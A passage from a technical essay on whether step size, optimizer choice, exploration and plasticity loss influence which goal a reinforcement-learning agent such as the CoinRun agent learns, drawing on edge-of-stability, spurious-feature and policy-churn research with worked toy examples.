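Step size may have little influence on the path training takes before it reaches the edge of stability. In many of the networks that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues studied, though not in their Transformer, runs at different step sizes followed the same path until each reached its own limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found much the same with ten optimizers and learning rates from one ten-millionth upward. At low rates, the loss and sharpness curves nearly coincided when plotted against distance travelled (the learning rate times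 the number of updates, corrected for momentum). But every run had 200,000 updates, so runs at lower rates did not get as far. Two agents trained this way could differ in their goals just because one stopped earlier on a shared path.

Lee and Lee also found that sharpness fell, rather than rising as usual, when the learning rate was high enough to put the limit below the network's initial sharpness. In either case the edge constrains curvature, but this doesn't establish whether an agent with a flatter solution is more likely to go for the coin. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to how well a network generalizes.

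### Momentum and Adam

Most optimizers add *momentum*, which bases each update on a combination of recent gradients and so changes the limit. Adam and RMSProp also rescale each weight's update, so the relevant quantity for them is the *preconditioned sharpness*, the largest curvature after the same rescaling. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, 2022) found that under full-batch Adam this quantity settles near $\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{\eta(1-\beta_1)}$, where $\beta_1$ sets how much weight the running average of gradients gives to older ones. At the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, that is $38/\eta$. The table gives the limits for the two CoinRun experiments with published learning rates.

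| Optimizer, with momentum of 0.9 where used | Limit | At η = 0.0005 | At η = 0.0001 | Curvature it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 4,000 | 20,000 | Raw |
| Polyak momentum | 3.8/η | 7,600 | 38,000 | Raw |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.36/η | 2,714 | 13,571 | Raw |
| RMSProp without momentum | 2/η | 4,000 | 20,000 | Rescaled |
| Adam | 38/η | 76,000 | 380,000 | Rescaled |

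If Langosco and colleagues kept Adam's usual $\beta_1$ and Shah and colleagues ran RMSProp without momentum, their limits on preconditioned sharpness were 76,000 and 20,000, respectively. Shah and colleagues' agent would then have had the tighter limit despite its smaller learning rate, so we can't tell from the published rates alone which agent was more constrained. Both teams also trained on minibatches, which tend to keep the preconditioned sharpness below these full-batch limits.

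The limit also constrains Adam less than it does plain gradient descent. When Adam enters a region that is too sharp, its swings produce large gradients, which increase the number it divides by. Its steps then shrink, so it can continue into still sharper regions. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues saw the raw sharpness keep rising while the rescaled sharpness stayed flat. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers this freedom, together with the higher limit from momentum, as a possible reason why Adam is so forgiving. Step size still mattered. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained an image network to the same loss at a range of learning rates, Adam reached flatter solutions at the higher ones.

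Even the rescaled sharpness can be misleading. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) found that it can remain well above the limit, especially without momentum. The gradient is almost zero along some very sharp directions, so the optimizer hardly moves along them. The curvature along the rescaled gradient stayed much closer to the limit.

Adam also changes the modified loss. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, showed that for most of training the extra term is approximately

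$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's components and $\beta_2$ sets the memory of the average of squared gradients. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The sign is negative, so the term works against small gradients, the opposite of its effect in plain gradient descent. It may reverse late in training, once the gradients are tiny.

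On this account, a larger step size strengthens Adam's pull toward steep regions, yet Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found flatter solutions at larger step sizes. Both can be right, because the formula is an approximation for small steps and breaks down at the edge of stability, the regime the experiments studied. So the direction of a step-size effect under Adam depends on the regime, and the published CoinRun settings don't show which regime those agents were in.

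### Large steps and misleading features

Barsbey and colleagues tested directly whether step size changes the features a network uses. Each of their artificial datasets pairs a difficult feature that always gives the correct answer with an easy one that usually does. In Double MNIST, for example, each image shows two digits. The answer is the left digit, but the right digit is brighter and usually matches it. In the test images, the two digits match no more often than chance.

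In the main experiments, the learning rate stayed constant and training continued until the network classified every training image correctly. The networks being compared therefore all fitted the same data, as the premise about fixed data requires. Each result averages at least three seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in several of the sweeps. *Conflicting examples* are training examples in which the easy feature gives the wrong answer.

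| Dataset and network | Conflicting examples | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, fully connected | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% to 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 25% | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% to 35.4% |

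Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, often by a large amount in the deeper networks. The fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR hardly changed, though it was tested over a narrower range of learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18 on Coloured MNIST with Adam, which makes the result more relevant to CoinRun.

Their explanation depends on how classifiers learn from mistakes. Early in training, a network picks up the easy feature and gets the conflicting examples wrong. Large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, charges heavily for confident errors and almost nothing for confident correct answers. If α is the share of conflicting examples, their share of the total loss is

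$$\frac{\alpha\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\alpha\,\ell_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{right}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\ell_{\text{right}}$ are the average losses on wrong and right answers. Suppose that α is 2.5 percent and that the network's score for its preferred class exceeds the other by 1. The conflicting examples then account for about 10 percent of the loss. If all the scores grow fivefold, they account for about 95 percent. The few exceptions now dominate the updates and push the network off the easy feature. At small step sizes the pressure is weaker, and the network can keep the easy feature while memorizing the exceptions.

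Barsbey and colleagues found that, across their datasets, test accuracy correlated very strongly with conflicting examples' peak share of the loss during training. This fits the explanation, but the correlation doesn't rule out a common cause.

Momentum and batch size had similar effects. On Coloured MNIST with ResNet-18, accuracy ranged from 68.4 to 91.2 percent as momentum varied, and from 68.4 to 90.3 percent as batch size varied. The timing of a high learning rate also mattered. In an experiment on ordinary photographs, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 updates preserved nearly all of the high rate's benefit.

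### Which examples gain at the edge

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied how the edge of stability affects different kinds of training example. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images, using full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. When sharpness reached the stability limit, they split each run into two copies. One kept the same learning rate, and the other used half that rate, which doubled its sharpness limit and moved it away from the edge for a while. The copies had identical weights and data up to the split, so any later difference came from the change in learning rate.

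The researchers tracked four groups of 50 images and compared the copies at equal distance travelled. The copy at the edge made faster progress on exceptions, both informative ones, which were unusual images the researchers had shifted far from their class average, and images they had deliberately mislabelled. The copy away from the edge made faster progress on typical images and on those that were hard to tell apart.

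A group of images gained only if its gradient pointed along the direction of greatest curvature and stayed large. When Kwag and colleagues shifted the unusual images by the same distance but in random directions, their gradients no longer added together and most of the advantage disappeared. When they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the gradients for the unusual images shrank as the network became confident about them, and only the mislabelled images still gained.

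In these results, the learning rate changed how quickly a network learned each group in fixed data, but they don't show whether it changes which of several perfect solutions the network reaches. The pattern held across other architectures and optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. The evidence on new data is weaker. Staying at the edge made the network more resistant to adversarial changes to hard-to-classify images in one setting and less resistant in another, and each result came from a single seed.

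### CoinRun with and without distinguishing levels

In CoinRun, the conflicting examples would be distinguishing levels. If Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism carries over, agents trained with larger steps should run past the coin less often when α is above zero. The effect should be easiest to see at shares of distinguishing levels where training could produce either outcome. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' gridworlds, for example, agents trained with a higher learning rate should need a smaller share of distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal, provided they still learn to play.

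At α = 0, the formula for the share of the loss gives zero at every level of confidence. There are no exceptions for larger steps to amplify, so the mechanism predicts nothing about the original CoinRun agents. None of Barsbey and colleagues' experiments tests this case, since every artificial dataset for which they state the share of conflicting examples had some. They also found that networks trained on ordinary photographs relied less on backgrounds at higher learning rates, which they attribute to hidden or rare spurious correlations. But ordinary photographs, unlike the original CoinRun levels, may well contain exceptions to these correlations.

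Kwag and colleagues' results suggest something similar. The edge could favour distinguishing levels if they all pull the network toward recognizing the coin. If the coins lie in random places and each level mainly teaches a different movement, the pulls might cancel. With no distinguishing levels, the edge can still favour some levels over others, but no level's reward depends on choosing the coin over the wall.

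The two-input model shows that step size could still have an effect at α = 0. The effect would have to come from the general pull toward some solutions over others, which does not inherently favour coins. In the model, which feature gained depended on the starting weights. In a real agent, the network's architecture and the appearance of the coin and the wall might push the effect in a consistent direction, but the theory does not predict which.

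The prediction for α above zero has a weakness as well, because an actor's gradient from a mistake shrinks as its confidence grows, while a classifier's gets larger. Suppose a classifier choosing between two classes gives the wrong one a probability of 99 percent. The label identifies the correct class, and the gradient on that class's score has size 0.99. When an actor with a 99 percent probability of moving right does so with a bad result, the gradient on that action's score is only 0.01 times the advantage. Larger steps might therefore even entrench the proxy. The critic is closer to a classifier. If it predicts a reward at the wall and none arrives, its error is large, and the correction could reach the actor through the layers they share.

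### A loss that keeps changing

The derivation of the modified loss assumes that $L$ is one smooth function throughout. Minibatch training already complicates this assumption. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) treats each update as following its own modified loss, which depends on the examples in the minibatch. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) recovers a single modified loss by averaging over the possible minibatch orders, but this works because the optimizer keeps returning to the same dataset.

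The edge-of-stability results also depend on a fixed loss. The limit of $2/\eta$ applies to the sharpness of the full training loss, and Kwag and colleagues computed every update from the same 10,000 images. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) provides a theory of the average path at the edge, but that path also depends on the particular loss. Even for a fixed loss, the theory becomes less accurate at large learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU units, a common component whose response has a sharp corner.

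Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism depends less on a fixed loss, since it requires only a steady supply of conflicting examples. But they compare networks that all fit the same training set, and that comparison requires the set to stay the same.

The CoinRun agents had a fixed dataset only for the 24 updates that PPO made on each batch of rollouts. By comparison, in one of Cohen, Kaur and colleagues' runs at a learning rate of 0.01, the swings took about 215 updates after sharpness crossed the limit to grow large enough to make the loss spike. Successive CoinRun batches may be similar enough for sharpness to build up across them, as if the loss were changing slowly. Their similarity depends on how far the policy moves between batches, and therefore partly on the step size.

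## How step size changes the data through the policy and exploration

A CoinRun agent trains on its own play, so step size can change both what the optimizer learns from a batch of rollouts and what the next batch contains. Let $w_k$ be the network's weights when the agent starts collecting batch $k$, and let $D_k$ be the rollouts it collects. Then

$$D_k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \pi_{w_k}), \qquad w_{k+1} = U_\eta(w_k, D_k).$$

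Here $\pi_{w_k}$ is the policy with weights $w_k$, $P$ is the distribution of its rollouts on the training levels, and $U_\eta$ represents all the updates the optimizer makes on the batch at step size $\eta$. With a fixed dataset, $D_k$ would be the same for every $k$, regardless of the policy.

### Two paths from step size to the learned goal

The step size $\eta$ affects training along the direct path, inside $U_\eta$, and along the data path, through the policy that collects the next batch. Two agents with the same seed and different step sizes play identically in the first batch because neither has been updated yet. Any difference between them after training on that batch is a direct effect. From the second batch on, they train on different data, so the differences between them combine both effects.

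With Langosco and colleagues' settings, the theory for a fixed loss applies for only 24 updates at a time. PPO then collects new rollouts, measures its probability ratios against the new policy, and computes new advantages with an updated critic. Even within those 24 updates, stability depends on the whole distribution of minibatches, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out.

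A small direct effect of step size could still add up over thousands of batches if it always acted in the same direction. But its direction depends on the data. In experiments by Kwag and colleagues, the edge of stability favoured some groups of examples over others. A policy that visits different places supplies different groups of examples, so it also changes what the optimizer's bias favours.

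### Two actions that pay the same

A policy with three actions shows how strong the data path can be. Actions A and B give a reward of 1, and action C gives 0. The policy is a *softmax*, which gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$ and a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$. All scores start at zero, so each action starts with a probability of one third. After the agent tries action $i$ and receives reward $r$, the simplest policy-gradient rule with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta r(1-\pi_i)$ to that action's score and subtracts $\eta r \pi_j$ from every other action $j$'s score.

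Suppose the agent happens to try A. Its score rises by $2\eta/3$ and the others fall by $\eta/3$, which gives

$$\pi_A = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-\eta}}.$$

| After one rewarded try of A | Step size 0.1 | Step size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.356 | 0.909 |
| Probability of B on the next try | 0.322 | 0.045 |
| Chance that the next ten tries are all A | 0.03% | 67% |
| Probability of A if the update subtracts the average reward | 0.341 | 0.576 |
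| Probability of A after three PPO passes over the same try | 0.405 | 0.909 |

With the small step, the agent will almost certainly try B soon and find that it pays as well. With the large step it will probably keep choosing A, and every further reward makes A likelier still. (A step size of 3 here is not comparable to the 0.0005 in CoinRun, where each score depends on a great many weights that all move together.)

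The outcome is different if an experimenter chooses the actions. Suppose the agent must try B on its second turn, and B pays. At step size 0.1, A and B both end up at about 0.34. At step size 3, B rises to 0.889 and A falls to 0.067. A large step therefore favours the most recently paid action on this fixed sequence, whereas an agent that chooses its own actions with a large step will most likely stay with the action that paid first.

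By symmetry, A and B are equally likely to yield reward first. Larger steps make each run commit to one goal sooner and increase the differences between runs with different seeds, but they don't make A more likely than B on average. This mechanism can shift the average goal of CoinRun agents only if something already gives one goal an advantage, for instance if an untrained agent tends to respond to the wall sooner than to the coin.

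Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns afterwards, published a toy model of the same kind on LessWrong in 2026. It too has three actions, two of which pay equally. With exact gradients, as if the agent could average over infinitely many tries, the ratio of the two paying actions follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(r - J),$$

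where $r$ is their common reward and $J$ is the policy's average reward. Whichever of the two starts out likelier keeps gaining on the other. If they start out equal they stay equal, at any learning rate.

Sampling breaks the tie. Geodesic simulated runs that started with the two actions equally likely, and the runs ended at different mixtures. They varied less with a lower learning rate, a larger batch and more steps. Geodesic changed all three settings together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate, but a rough calculation suggests that it should matter. If each update averages $n$ tries, sampling noise contributes a variance of about $\eta^2 s^2/n$ to the gap between the two scores, where $s^2$ is the variance from a single try. Covering a distance $T$ (the step size times the number of updates) takes $T/\eta$ updates, so the noise adds up to

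$$\frac{T}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2 s^2}{n} = \frac{\eta\, T s^2}{n}.$$

Doubling the step size therefore spreads the runs about as much as halving the batch does.

Geodesic also replaced the actions with internal motives. One motive usually fails at the task, and two succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The starting mixture determined which successful motive dominated, and the training results looked the same in every case. This closely resembles the coin and the end of the level when α is zero. Geodesic offers these models as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave this way.

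### What PPO does to the feedback

PPO learns from advantages instead of raw rewards, which weakens this loop but doesn't remove it. In the example, the expected reward is 2/3, so a perfect critic would give A an advantage of 1/3 instead of 1. At step size 3, A's probability would then rise to 0.576 instead of 0.909. Once the agent almost never chooses C, both rewarded actions have advantages near zero, so its current mixture of the two tends to persist. Geodesic's simulations compared each reward with the others in its group, which has a similar effect, but the runs still diverged.

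The clip limits policy changes mainly when steps are small. With a clip range of 0.2, PPO stops increasing A's probability once it passes 0.4. At step size 0.1, three passes over the same rewarded try, with an advantage of 1, bring the probability to 0.405. At step size 3, the first pass alone raises it to 0.909. The clip blocks further increases on the second and third passes but doesn't bring the probability back down.

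The entropy bonus pulls the probabilities back toward an even spread. At the weight of 0.01 that Langosco and colleagues used, and with A's probability at 0.909, this pull is about a tenth as strong as the average push toward A. The push fades as C becomes rare, so the bonus could eventually restore the balance between A and B, though perhaps long after the agent has learned other things from a narrow set of experiences. The comparison would differ in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues normalized the rewards and the critic's errors add noise.

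### Policy churn

In a neural network, an update based on one situation also changes behaviour in others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much in agents related to DQN. In DQN, a network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent usually takes the *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimate. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 percent of states for one agent and 6 percent for another. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change it in 10 percent of states, the median guess was 1,000.

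This constant change, or *churn*, is a form of exploration. DQN agents normally take an occasional random action so that they don't repeat themselves. Schaul and colleagues switched this off after an early phase, and in many games their main agent did just as well. They also removed the churn from the agent's play by having it act on an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, and this sometimes hurt performance. With both the random actions and the churn removed, performance collapsed in most games.

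Schaul and colleagues think churn arises when updates are noisy and each one can change the network's output for every state, and they list large learning rates among the sources of noise. Their direct evidence is limited. In Catch, a small game where a paddle catches a falling ball, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced churn after the agent had mastered the game. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, which is closer to PPO, churn was about as high as in the other agents and fell to zero as the learning rate did. The zero endpoint is weak evidence, since a network can't change at all when its learning rate is zero.

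Churn also persisted in training on data from a frozen policy. The updates therefore cause churn directly, and it affects the training data only when the agent acts on the changed policy.

PPO's clip gives limited protection here because it applies only to the actions in the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the change in a network's outputs for states outside the minibatch, and describes how churn in the value estimates contributes to churn in the policy, and vice versa. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic share most of their network, so an update to one can easily change the other's outputs.

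Still, a change in churn need not change exploration very much. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of the benefit of churn when they refreshed the acting network only about once every 1,000 updates, so the usual amount of churn is far more than exploration requires. Moderately smaller steps might therefore reduce churn considerably without much changing the range of experiences. The study supports the links from step size to churn and from churn to the data, but because it measured scores and not goals, it doesn't show that an agent with more churn learns a different goal.

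Schaul and colleagues speculate that practitioners have unknowingly selected for churn by keeping the settings that happened to explore well, though they say they have no evidence for this. If they are right, a learning rate tuned for reward may have worked well partly because of the data it produced, which is another reason to treat published learning rates with care.

### Unseen starting states

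The strongest theoretical reason to doubt that results on fixed data carry over to reinforcement learning comes from control theory. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies a linear controller that has to bring a moving linear system to rest. The training objective is the squared size of the system's state, a list of numbers, summed over time. Training uses only some starting states, so infinitely many controllers minimize this objective, and they behave differently from one another when the system starts in other states.

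Razin and colleagues proved that a controller that starts at zero learns nothing about directions it never visits in training, so its response to a state lying entirely in such a direction stays at exactly zero. They also constructed a system whose state visits every direction. In that system, the trained controller worked from starting states not seen in training, almost perfectly when training episodes were long.

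In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. But among the controllers that minimize the training cost, the one with the smallest weights does nothing from starting states not seen in training. Policy gradient did better than that controller on the constructed system, so it can't have been minimizing the size of the weights, and the usual account of implicit bias in supervised learning gives the wrong answer here.

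Their theorems don't compare step sizes, but the smallest version of their constructed system makes a comparison easy. The state is a point in a plane, and without control each time step swaps its two coordinates. Training always starts at distance 1 along the horizontal axis and lasts two steps. Let $a$ be the fraction of the distance that remains after one step from the horizontal axis, and $b$ the fraction that remains after one step from the vertical axis. Both equal 1 before training. The training cost and the updates are

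$$1 + a^2 + a^2b^2, \qquad a \leftarrow a - 2\eta a(1+b^2), \qquad b \leftarrow b - 2\eta a^2 b.$$

Any controller with $a = 0$ is perfect in training, whatever the value of $b$. But $b$ determines what the controller does when an episode starts on the vertical axis, which never happens in training.

With $\eta = 0.25$, the step size in Razin and colleagues' result, one update gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $b$ ends at about 0.70, and with vanishingly small steps it ends at about 0.75. So step size can select among equally good policies in reinforcement learning, at least in a very simple problem. After one time step from the unseen start, the remaining squared distance is 0.25 with $\eta = 0.25$ and 0.57 with vanishingly small steps.

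The difference arises from the states the controller visits. It learns about the vertical axis only while it still performs the training task badly enough to end up there, which is why the update for $b$ contains $a^2$. With a large step, the controller learns a lot from the first trajectory, when it still performs badly. With small steps, it improves gradually, so later trajectories hardly reach the vertical axis and it learns little from them. If it were always given states on both axes and trained to shrink each one in one time step, it would learn to handle both perfectly at any step size small enough for training to converge.

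Larger steps preserved the benefit of early exploration in this problem but cut exploration short in the three-action example, so the sign of the effect that step size has through the data evidently depends on the task. Both problems are also far simpler than CoinRun. The control problem has exact gradients and no random actions. Razin and colleagues confirmed the role of exploration in experiments with neural networks, but they did not test whether step size has the same influence there.

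### The edge of stability on fixed and changing data

In results on fixed data, sharpness settles at the limit set by the step size. *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca, 2023) tested whether the same happens in reinforcement learning with DQN and C51, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of future reward and trains with cross-entropy. Both learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. The experiments used gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200, or at 360 with momentum of 0.8.

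They compared training on three fixed datasets with ordinary online training, in which the agent fills the buffer itself. The table shows how the sharpness compares with the limit.

| Training data | DQN, Breakout | DQN, Space Invaders | C51 with momentum, Breakout | C51 without momentum, Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: greedy play by a trained agent | At the limit | At the limit | Not always as high as the limit | Near the limit |
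| Fixed: the same, with 30% random actions | At the limit | At the limit | Not always as high as the limit | Near the limit |
| Fixed: another agent's final replay buffer | At the limit | At the limit | Not always as high as the limit | Near the limit |
| Changing: the agent's own experience | Levelled off below | Rose above | Far above, later below | Far above |

For DQN, all three fixed datasets produced the edge of stability. The third was collected by a policy that was changing at the time, so a mixture of old policies doesn't prevent the effect. The effect weakened or disappeared only when the agent's current behaviour kept altering its own data, and even then the direction depended on the game.

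Sharpness was also a poor guide to what an agent had learned. DQN agents earned little reward when trained on purely greedy play and far more when the dataset included random actions, but their sharpness behaved the same way in both cases.

These results come from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and from networks with a single convolutional layer. Iordan and colleagues used only one learning rate, so they could see where sharpness settled relative to one limit, but not whether it would follow the limit to a new value. They did not train the agents under study with Adam or measure goals. They also did not test PPO, where the edge of stability might be weaker still because PPO's rollouts change faster than DQN's replay buffer.

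Later work examined sharpness under PPO and Adam. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied agents with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. The policy outputs an average action and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, so σ measures how much the agent explores. They proved that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as exploration shrinks, and sharpness grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Halving the noise should therefore make the loss about four times as sharp.

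To test this, they trained 30 simulated robot-arm agents and reset σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Because σ jumped while everything else changed slowly, any sudden change in sharpness was probably due to σ. Sharpness scaled roughly as $1/\sigma^2$, and gradient size grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$.

Exploration can therefore change the loss surface, and with it the largest step size at which training stays stable. This makes the two paths even harder to separate, because a step size that causes σ to shrink early also creates a sharper loss, on which the same step size has a different direct effect. Adam's rescaling should weaken this effect. If the gradient grows as $1/\sigma$, the rescaled sharpness that matters for Adam would grow roughly as $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$. Grieco and colleagues measured only the ordinary sharpness and did not test whether it settles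 at a limit set by the learning rate.

CoinRun has discrete actions and no σ, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The effect may even reverse, because as a softmax policy becomes confident, the gradient from the action it usually takes shrinks, whereas the gradient for a policy with continuous actions grows.

### Can exploration matter when α is zero?

An obvious objection is that none of this can apply to the original CoinRun agent, because no amount of exploration could have shown it that the reward came from the coin and not from reaching the end of the level. If the data could never show this, how step size changed them seems irrelevant.

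The objection does show that when α is zero, a step size can't help the agent by leading it to a level where the two goals conflict, because no such level exists. But the data can influence what an agent learns even without a counterexample. In the two-input model, the starting weights determined which feature gained from larger steps. Early rollouts affect later training in a similar way, because they produce the weights from which it continues.

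Step size can affect what those early rollouts contain. An agent that keeps dying in the first pit sees many level starts and few coins. An agent that learns early to hold down "right" will receive its first rewards after long runs to the right, which could strengthen the features associated with running. In both cases the rewards are compatible with both goals, but the images and actions that precede them differ. Whether these early differences last depends partly on how well the network can still learn later on.

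Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed that an agent's own behaviour can create a misleading correlation. In one of their mazes, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two exits gives a reward. A trained agent always takes one route after green and another after purple, so it can rely on its location instead of remembering the signal. They call this *policy confounding*. When they added ice that pushed the agent from one route to the other, PPO agents went to the wrong exit.

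At first, the PPO agents improved in both the original maze and the icy one. Their performance on ice declined only after they had settled on fixed routes. DQN agents with a buffer of 10,000 experiences also declined, but those with a buffer of 100,000, which still held data from earlier policies, did not. Replacing 20 percent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, though random noise was not enough in another. So the breadth of the data affected what agents learned, even though the maze and the reward stayed the same. A step size that makes a policy settle sooner might bring the decline forward, but Suau and colleagues did not vary the step size.

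Their case differs from CoinRun, as they point out, because Langosco and colleagues built the correlation between the coin and the end of the level into the environment, whereas the maze agents created theirs by always taking the same routes. *Breaking Habits* (2025) makes the same distinction between correlations that an agent helps to form and those that it merely encounters. In the maze, wandering off the usual route breaks the correlation. In CoinRun with α at zero, wandering can't separate the coin from the end of the level in a way that changes which goal is rewarded. It can only affect the many looser associations around them, such as which platform, jump or view of the wall usually comes before the reward.

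The agent learns from individual frames, while the objection also treats each level as a single event. An agent that jumps near the end may touch the wall above the coin a moment before it lands on the coin and gets the reward. Such frames would favour learning to pursue the coin rather than the wall, and how often they occur depends on how the agent moves. But with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a delay of ten steps reduces the reward's discounted value by only about 1 percent, so the signal would be faint.

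When α is above zero, exploration can also reveal the difference between the goals. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2 percent of levels. The agent gets positive evidence for the coin only if it touches it in those levels. If it does so with probability 0.322, as with action B after a small step in the three-action example, 0.64 percent of all episodes provide that evidence. If the probability is 0.045, as after a large step, only 0.09 percent do. Committing early to running right would therefore reduce this evidence about as much as cutting α by a factor of seven, even though the level generator hasn't changed.

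But an agent that runs past the coin also collects more evidence against its own goal. Suppose an ordinary level takes 100 steps, but on a distinguishing level the agent gets stuck at the end wall, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, until the limit of 1,000. At an α of 2 percent, the distinguishing levels then supply

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1000}{0.02 \times 1000 + 0.98 \times 100} \approx 17\%$$

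of the frames on which the agent trains. These frames teach the critic that waiting at the wall pays nothing, even if they don't show the actor what would pay instead.

If Barsbey and colleagues' finding about image classifiers carries over, larger steps would also make the network learn more from each exception it encounters. This direct effect would encourage the agent to seek the coin, while reduced exploration would encourage it to seek the wall. If a sweep of learning rates found no difference in how often agents run past the coin, two substantial effects could therefore be cancelling each other out.

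## Plasticity loss and the drifting effective learning rate

A CoinRun agent's early rollouts can affect its final goal only if their effects last through the rest of training. When α is zero, they might last because nothing in the reward favours a change. They might also last because the network gets worse at learning from new data, a problem called *plasticity loss*. Step size can contribute to this loss, and the weights often grow as it happens, which changes the effect of a given step size.

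### How networks lose plasticity

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity loss by comparing two networks on the same new task. One starts from the weights that earlier training left behind ($w_{\text{old}}$), and the other starts from fresh random weights ($w_{\text{fresh}}$). If $O$ stands for running the optimizer on the new task and $L$ is the loss on that task, the plasticity loss is

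$$L\big(O(w_{\text{old}})\big) - L\big(O(w_{\text{fresh}})\big).$$

A positive value means the earlier training did more harm than good. This can happen in reinforcement learning even if the game never changes, because the policy keeps altering the data and the critic's targets keep moving.

The survey covers about 50 remedies for plasticity loss, but researchers have not settled on a cause. Networks that have lost plasticity often have many inactive units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If an update makes the input negative on every training example, the unit's gradient vanishes and plain gradient descent can't reactivate it. A unit whose input is always positive is also a problem because it acts as a linear function, which makes the network less flexible.

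Large weights are another common symptom. A critic that must predict ever larger returns makes large errors, which produce large gradients and make the weights grow. This effect is probably weak in CoinRun, where an episode's return never exceeds 10. Growing weights often bring a sharper loss surface, and shrinking exploration can also sharpen it, as Grieco and colleagues found in their robot-arm agents. But sharpness can't fully explain plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which one method made the loss surface much flatter, yet periodically resetting part of the network earned more reward while leaving the surface considerably sharper.

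There is less evidence that step size itself causes plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues cite work on offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed record of past play. In that work, high learning rates tended to produce dead units and make the network's internal features less varied. Because the record was fixed, changing data can't have caused the effect. The effect may be weaker or stronger under PPO, where the data keep changing.

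### How growing weights change the step size

Many networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale the network's signals to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, a property called *scale invariance*. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to define an *effective learning rate*, which accounts for the size of the weights.

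If $f(cw) = f(w)$ for every positive $c$, then the gradient at $cw$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $w$. Write the weights as $w = Nu$, where $N$ is their norm (their overall length as a vector) and $u$ has norm 1. A plain gradient step is then

$$Nu - \eta\,\nabla f(Nu) = N\left(u - \frac{\eta}{N^2}\,\nabla f(u)\right).$$

The factor $N$ outside the brackets has no effect on the output. The network therefore learns as if its weights had norm 1 and its step size were $\eta/N^2$. If the optimizer first divides the gradient by its norm, the effective rate is $\eta/N$ instead, which is approximately the case for Adam and RMSProp. Doubling the weight norm cuts the effective rate to a quarter under plain gradient descent and to about half under Adam.

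An Adam agent with a set rate of 0.0005 whose weights grow fivefold would therefore finish training with the same effective rate as an agent at 0.0001 whose weights haven't grown. Larger steps also make the weights grow faster. Rescaling the weights doesn't change a scale-invariant function, so its gradient is always at right angles to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, an update of length $s$ along the gradient therefore increases the squared norm of the weights from $N^2$ to $N^2 + s^2$.

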